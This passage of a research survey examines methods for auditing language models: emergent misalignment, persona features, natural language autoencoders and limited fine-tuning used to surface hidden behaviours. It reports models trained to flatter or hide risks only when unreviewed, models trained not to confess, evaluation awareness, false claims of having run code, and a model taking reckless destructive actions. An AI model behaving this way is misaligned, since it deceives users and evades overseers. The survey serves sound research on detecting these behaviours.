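|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Narrow bad training changes answers on unrelated subjects | What inside the model connects the subjects |
| Activations | Persona features can cause and suppress the effect | Whether training depends on them |
| Weights | A rank-one change can be enough | What that change makes use of |
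| Training data | The share, form and implied intent of bad examples matter | Which earlier data made the effect possible |

No line of evidence was fully independent of the others. Everyone who studied activations, weights or data already knew the behavioural result, and most used the same questions and a similar judge. Overlapping teams ran the rank-one experiments and found the shared direction. Wang and colleagues identified the persona features, reported the mixture results, and used the features to interpret the mixtures.

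Two groups, working at about the same time, found directions that control misalignment, which is the closest thing here to separate discovery. Wang and colleagues used an SAE on GPT-4o, while Soligo and colleagues used differences in average activations in much smaller open models. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one SAE or one model. But both methods read activations, and both groups trained on bad advice written by language models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake caused by that kind of data.

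The rank-one result is limited as confirmation from the weights, because a rank-one change to a matrix can only shift its output along one line. Finding a single important direction in that model's activations is therefore not surprising. It is more informative that models with higher-rank changes, trained on different advice, also share a direction.

Nadaf made a more demanding comparison of activations and weights. He first gave an untuned Qwen2.5-14B the same text after a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and used the differences in activations to define a small persona subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random one had no effect. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the broad misalignment may have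 disappeared because the model had no bad behaviour to generalise from.

When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal. This may be because the updates changed the inputs to unchanged weights that already wrote to the subspace. If so, an auditor who looked for the persona directly in the weight updates could miss it even though it was active.

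### The dispute over a shared direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the shared direction comes from similar training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased it to 15.3%.

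This is a serious problem for the idea of one general misalignment direction. Nadaf's comparison of trained models and the study of attention heads both used Turner and colleagues' three advice datasets on Qwen2.5 models, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on code.

Li and colleagues' result is less clearly evidence against the persona features, which Wang and colleagues found to be active in GPT-4o models trained on either code or advice. A direction computed as an average difference includes everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, including their style. Suppose two directions share one component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 3, perpendicular to the others. Their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, although the shared component may be the one that causes misalignment. Two directions can therefore share a feature and still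 have low similarity, though this wouldn't explain why removing the code direction made the medical model worse. Measuring the directions and the persona features on the same models would help settle the question.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, in which misalignment spreads to questions the original model represents similarly to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions drew worse answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 means a perfect inverse ordering. It would probably have been weaker for individual questions, since the team averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each combination.

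Other results support the same idea. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues' experiments with question layouts support the idea without using activations. Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, which reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%. These behavioural experiments complement the activation-based evidence well because they changed the format directly, whereas a correlation with distance might have come from some other property of the questions.

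Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil, the answers were not consistently worse on questions closer to the training data. But the correlation varied widely between the four models; it was −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another. A persona that training strengthens more on some questions than on others would also fit both sets of findings. Persona features may explain what form misalignment takes, while distance from the training data may explain where it appears.

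*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives a different reason not to equate emergent misalignment with a fixed set of features. In that paper, blocking selected SAE features during fine-tuning suppresses misalignment, but with longer training the misalignment can return through other directions in the same layer. Blocking more features suppresses it further. An auditor who monitored only the original features might conclude that the misalignment was gone.

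### How reliably the effect appears

Later studies disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of their models, and Li and colleagues found it in newer ones, including Qwen3.5-27B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. Differences in training data and in the standard for a consistent effect may explain part of the disagreement.

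Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code in Qwen2.5-14B's answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on educational code. In the first training step, insecure code did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than educational code did. But ordinary chat data pushed it harder than either, so this internal measure would be a poor warning sign.

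Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it does, because in their experiments the model kept improving at the narrow task after misalignment had begun to grow. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early avoids misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the task. These findings are compatible if the training that adds the last few per cent of performance also causes the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because changing the training schedule did not produce better-aligned models that had learned the narrow task equally well.

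Some of these disagreements may come from the behavioural test that all four lines of evidence rely on. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the usual misalignment rate depends on a few questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores, and can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern inside GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Comparing features with separate behaviours could therefore reveal disagreements that don't show up in a single misalignment score.

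## Audits of models with no planted answer

In an auditing game, someone knows the right answer. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers had not planted the broad misbehaviour, but they knew which models had been trained on bad data. An auditor who examines an ordinary model before its release knows neither the right answer nor whether the model learned from bad data. If two methods agree about that model, the auditor has no known answer to check them against, and both may be wrong.

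Without an answer key, an auditor can see two tools agree more often and not know that their agreement has become less reliable. In the earlier worked example, both tools flag 10% of all models when their errors are independent, and 16% when a shared cause gives them some of the same false alarms. The extra 6 percentage points are all false alarms, but the auditor sees only that the second pair of tools agrees more often.

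When a model has no planted answer, auditors can partly make up for this by testing what an explanation predicts about new experiments. If an explanation attributes a model's odd answer to one phrase in the prompt, removing the phrase should change the answer. This experiment can show that the explanation is wrong even when nobody knows the full cause.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

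Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, turned this idea into an automated procedure called CHIVE. In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. The function's parameters were named max and min, but its arithmetic could produce numbers above max. Gemma missed this in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

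CHIVE finds such cases by collecting 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. A second model counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Claude also writes an explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits because the explanation may be partly wrong.

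They built a test from these effects. Each item claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped those in between. The wide gap is sensible, since the difference between rates measured on two sets of 30 answers can have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

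A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call an activation-based tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

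The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
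| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. For Opus, the team varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call. The differences from the conversation-only score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. These results rule out a large benefit under these conditions.

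The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, the predictor changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools usually described both the suspected part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The NLA explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they were somewhat informative, but nearly all of that information was already visible in the conversation.

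An NLA's description can be plausible but suggest the wrong cause. In one case, Gemma had to look up goals on the streaming site Twitch, and it chose the channel of a famous streamer, "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the choice to Gemma having produced the name itself and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. However, changing the default stopped Gemma from choosing xqc.

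Some kinds of interpretability tools have helped in auditing games, where the behaviour is planted, but that success may not predict how useful they are when a behaviour arises naturally. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning adds something to the activations that doesn't fit the context, such as a secret word absent from the conversation. An auditor can find it by looking for anything out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part matters.

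The test has limits that favour the conversation-only predictor. A prompt edit could isolate every cause tested, but developers mostly want interpretability tools for causes that no edit can isolate, such as an unspoken belief that a conversation is a test. The predictor could not steer the model or change its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Some claims may have been impossible for any method to predict, so nobody knows how much room for improvement there was.

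Interpretability researchers often reply that their tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a real model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The team knew the causes when it wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a tool's suggestion is less useful if an auditor could have got it by asking a model.

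Asking the model about itself did not provide extra evidence either. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own answers, and also trained each model to predict the other's answers using the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models seem to have learned to do this from the training data, and they showed no sign of special access to their own workings.

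CHIVE only needs to sample answers, and each investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. When the relevant edit to the input is possible, testing it is cheaper and more reliable than using any of the three tools. The test shows which part of the input matters, but not which weights or training examples are responsible.

### What a description of an activation establishes

During training, an NLA's description counts as good if the second model can use it to closely reconstruct the original activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

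Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of this objection on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test rebuilds an activation from each of two competing descriptions and selects the description whose rebuilt activation is closer to the original. It selected the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the alternative described a different conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it selected the correct one only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes 50%, so this result could be chance.

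The NLA was more sensitive to a description's wording than to its truth. Lightly rewording a description without changing its claims increased the error in the rebuilt activation by an average of 1.78 degrees, while a false claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. The test was also easier than a human reader's task, because it compared each description with the real activation, which a reader never sees.

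However, the result comes from one NLA, one position in each text and only 35 conversations. Denamganaï also assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Where that description is wrong about the altered claim, neither version should win, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the altered claims concerned the content of the conversation, so the test does not measure how well an NLA describes a model's plans or intentions.

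Denamganaï cites a separate experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports the objection more directly. They started one NLA's training with implausible descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, explaining 68% of their variation compared with 70%, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Good reconstruction therefore does little to rule out false descriptions.

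NLAs have been better at telling a model with a behaviour from one without it than at telling true descriptions from false ones. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies one NLA to three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. The NLA gave different descriptions for the three copies on identical text, so it cannot have been merely summarising the text.

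In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. For each of four original models, they tested 20 versions fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and recovered the word for most of them before the fine-tuned model had generated any text. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the method did not depend on finding the right question. On models showing emergent misalignment, the NLA beat a black-box baseline but did not match the best existing comparison methods.

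These successes are consistent with the failure in CHIVE because all the models had been narrowly fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues had already detected traces of such fine-tuning when models processed unrelated text.

### A baseline that looks things up

The apparent insight of activation-based tools may also come from the text used to train them. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested this by building HARP, a method that needs no training. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, a language-model agent finds the most similar stored ones, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It then averages those activations to get a direction for the theme, removes that direction from the new activation, and repeats the search with what is left.

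On Gemma 2 9B, HARP matched or beat an SAE and an activation oracle at finding the main concepts in an activation, detecting a given concept, steering, and recovering secrets. When finding the main concepts, it covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the relevant content as the trained tools. The SAE was trained on roughly a billion activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained tools extract little that a search of their training data would miss.

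The concept-finding task rewards an accurate summary of the input, and the NLA in Denamganaï's test also provided such a summary. A tool could do badly on this task and still be useful for learning what a model does with its input. HARP's success also depends on the stored text. It did poorly on summaries of legislation until the researchers added some legal documents.

Retrieval is most useful to an auditor as a control. If looking up similar activations produces the same themes as an SAE, the SAE has added little beyond a convenient summary. The agreement also would not strongly confirm the themes, because both methods start from the same activation.

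### Training a model slightly to see what emerges

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model should relearn a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They fine-tune the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. The useful range is 3–25%, but in most experiments the trainable parameters belong to a small LoRA adapter, so this is a far smaller share of the whole model.

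A language model scores how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour. The researchers divide that score by the score after training all the trainable parameters:

recovered elicitability = score with a fraction p trained / score with everything trained

If a model scores 60 after full training and 45 after training with p = 5%, the ratio is 0.75. A high ratio suggests that the behaviour was already there only if it is high compared with the ratio for a control, which is another model or another behaviour. p must also be large enough for the model to learn something, but small enough that not every model learns everything.

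The team first trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave, for example by flattering the user or failing to mention obvious risks, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten attacks based on prefilling or unusual personas elicited the misbehaviour from these models no more often than from well-behaved controls. After limited training at 5%, each of the five models showed its own behaviour more strongly than the controls did. When the team instead trained each model on all five behaviours in turn, four of the models recovered their own behaviour almost completely and the other behaviours much less. The exception was the model originally trained to leave tasks unfinished, a behaviour that no model learned well.

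The controls may have exaggerated the first result, because they had learned to behave well under the same prompts that triggered misbehaviour in the other models and so may have been unusually resistant to learning it. A second experiment used an ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control for seven AuditBench models, all trained on conversations and then trained with KTO not to confess. The method separated all seven from the control, most clearly at 10–20%, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model biased against AI regulation, for example, they dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. The team had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so this result can't be used as a general detection rate.

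The remaining tests used behaviours that nobody had planted. Soligo and colleagues had found that Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. With 15–25% of the adapter trained, Gemma reached about the level of distress it showed after full training, and the other two did not. In a second comparison, Gemma learned distress with 5% of the adapter trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds. The two figures for distress, 15–25% and 5%, differ too much for an auditor to apply a threshold from one experiment to another.

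Chowdhury and colleagues had used a large automated search to find prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had no way to run code. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5%, limited training gave a ratio of 0.64 for the false claims of running code and zero for the other two behaviours.

This agrees with the prompt search, but there is another possible explanation. Developers usually train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, and that training could make both behaviours harder to learn. Falsely claiming to have run code looks much more like an ordinary helpful answer. A better control would be a behaviour that Qwen has never shown but that other models learn as easily as they learn to make this false claim. The Gemma experiment with other models is stronger here because it tests the same behaviour in each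 model, although models from different developers may differ in how easily they learn anything.

### Whether limited training is independent of other methods

Kane and colleagues say their method works by a different mechanism from others and is therefore useful in combination with them. They do not test this by comparing the methods' errors, but their first experiment supports part of the claim, because their method distinguished models that ten prompt-based attacks could not. Their method avoids the main weakness of behavioural tests, since the auditor does not have to find the trigger.

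Limited training changes a model's weights and then has a judge assess its outputs, so it is a joint method. A judge that mistakes politeness for flattery would mislead both this method and an ordinary behavioural test. Limited training most resembles the fine-tuning that exposed Cedar in the underperformance game. If a behaviour is easy to learn, limited training could raise a false alarm, much as that fine-tuning did, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence.

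The method also needs a hypothesis, because someone has to write the examples. In both natural cases, the hypothesis came from earlier behavioural research. The training still tested it separately, but the team knew which result to expect.

Comparing weights or activations might fail on different models than limited training does, but no one has tested these methods on the same set of models. Such a comparison would require rates of missed cases and false alarms, which Kane and colleagues acknowledge they have not established. Their experiments used about 541 GPU-hours in total, and one run on the Gemma-sized models took about one GPU-hour. An auditor would need several runs for each suspected behaviour and its controls. Even a positive result would not reveal what triggers the behaviour.

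### Developers' audits of their own models

Developers have combined behavioural tests with analysis of model internals in real audits, but outsiders usually have only the developer's account. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them.

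The two findings are consistent, but neither confirms the other. Behavioural tests established what the model did, while the claim about awareness came from analysing its internals. A model might represent the idea of breaking a rule because the text in front of it contains rules and destructive commands, whether or not it has judged its own action to be wrong. One way to separate these explanations would be to change only whether the user had authorised the action, keeping the action and the wording as similar as possible. If the signal stayed the same, that would be evidence against the claim about awareness.

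Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 is often aware of being evaluated and does not always say so. Šekrst and Geld discuss how Anthropic's researchers checked a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6, which was based on an NLA's readings. The researchers compared test conversations with real ones, made prompts more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested. The readings changed as expected each time, which shows that they track some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, so the checks do not establish that the model believes it is being tested.

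Another case from the Opus 4.6 work comes closest to a successful cross-check on a natural fault. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to search the fine-tuning data. They found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. The training data could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong, and it did not depend on the NLA's wording. But this is one of the four causes that older Claude models could often guess from the behaviour alone, so the data provided most of the evidence, and an auditor might have looked there without the NLA.
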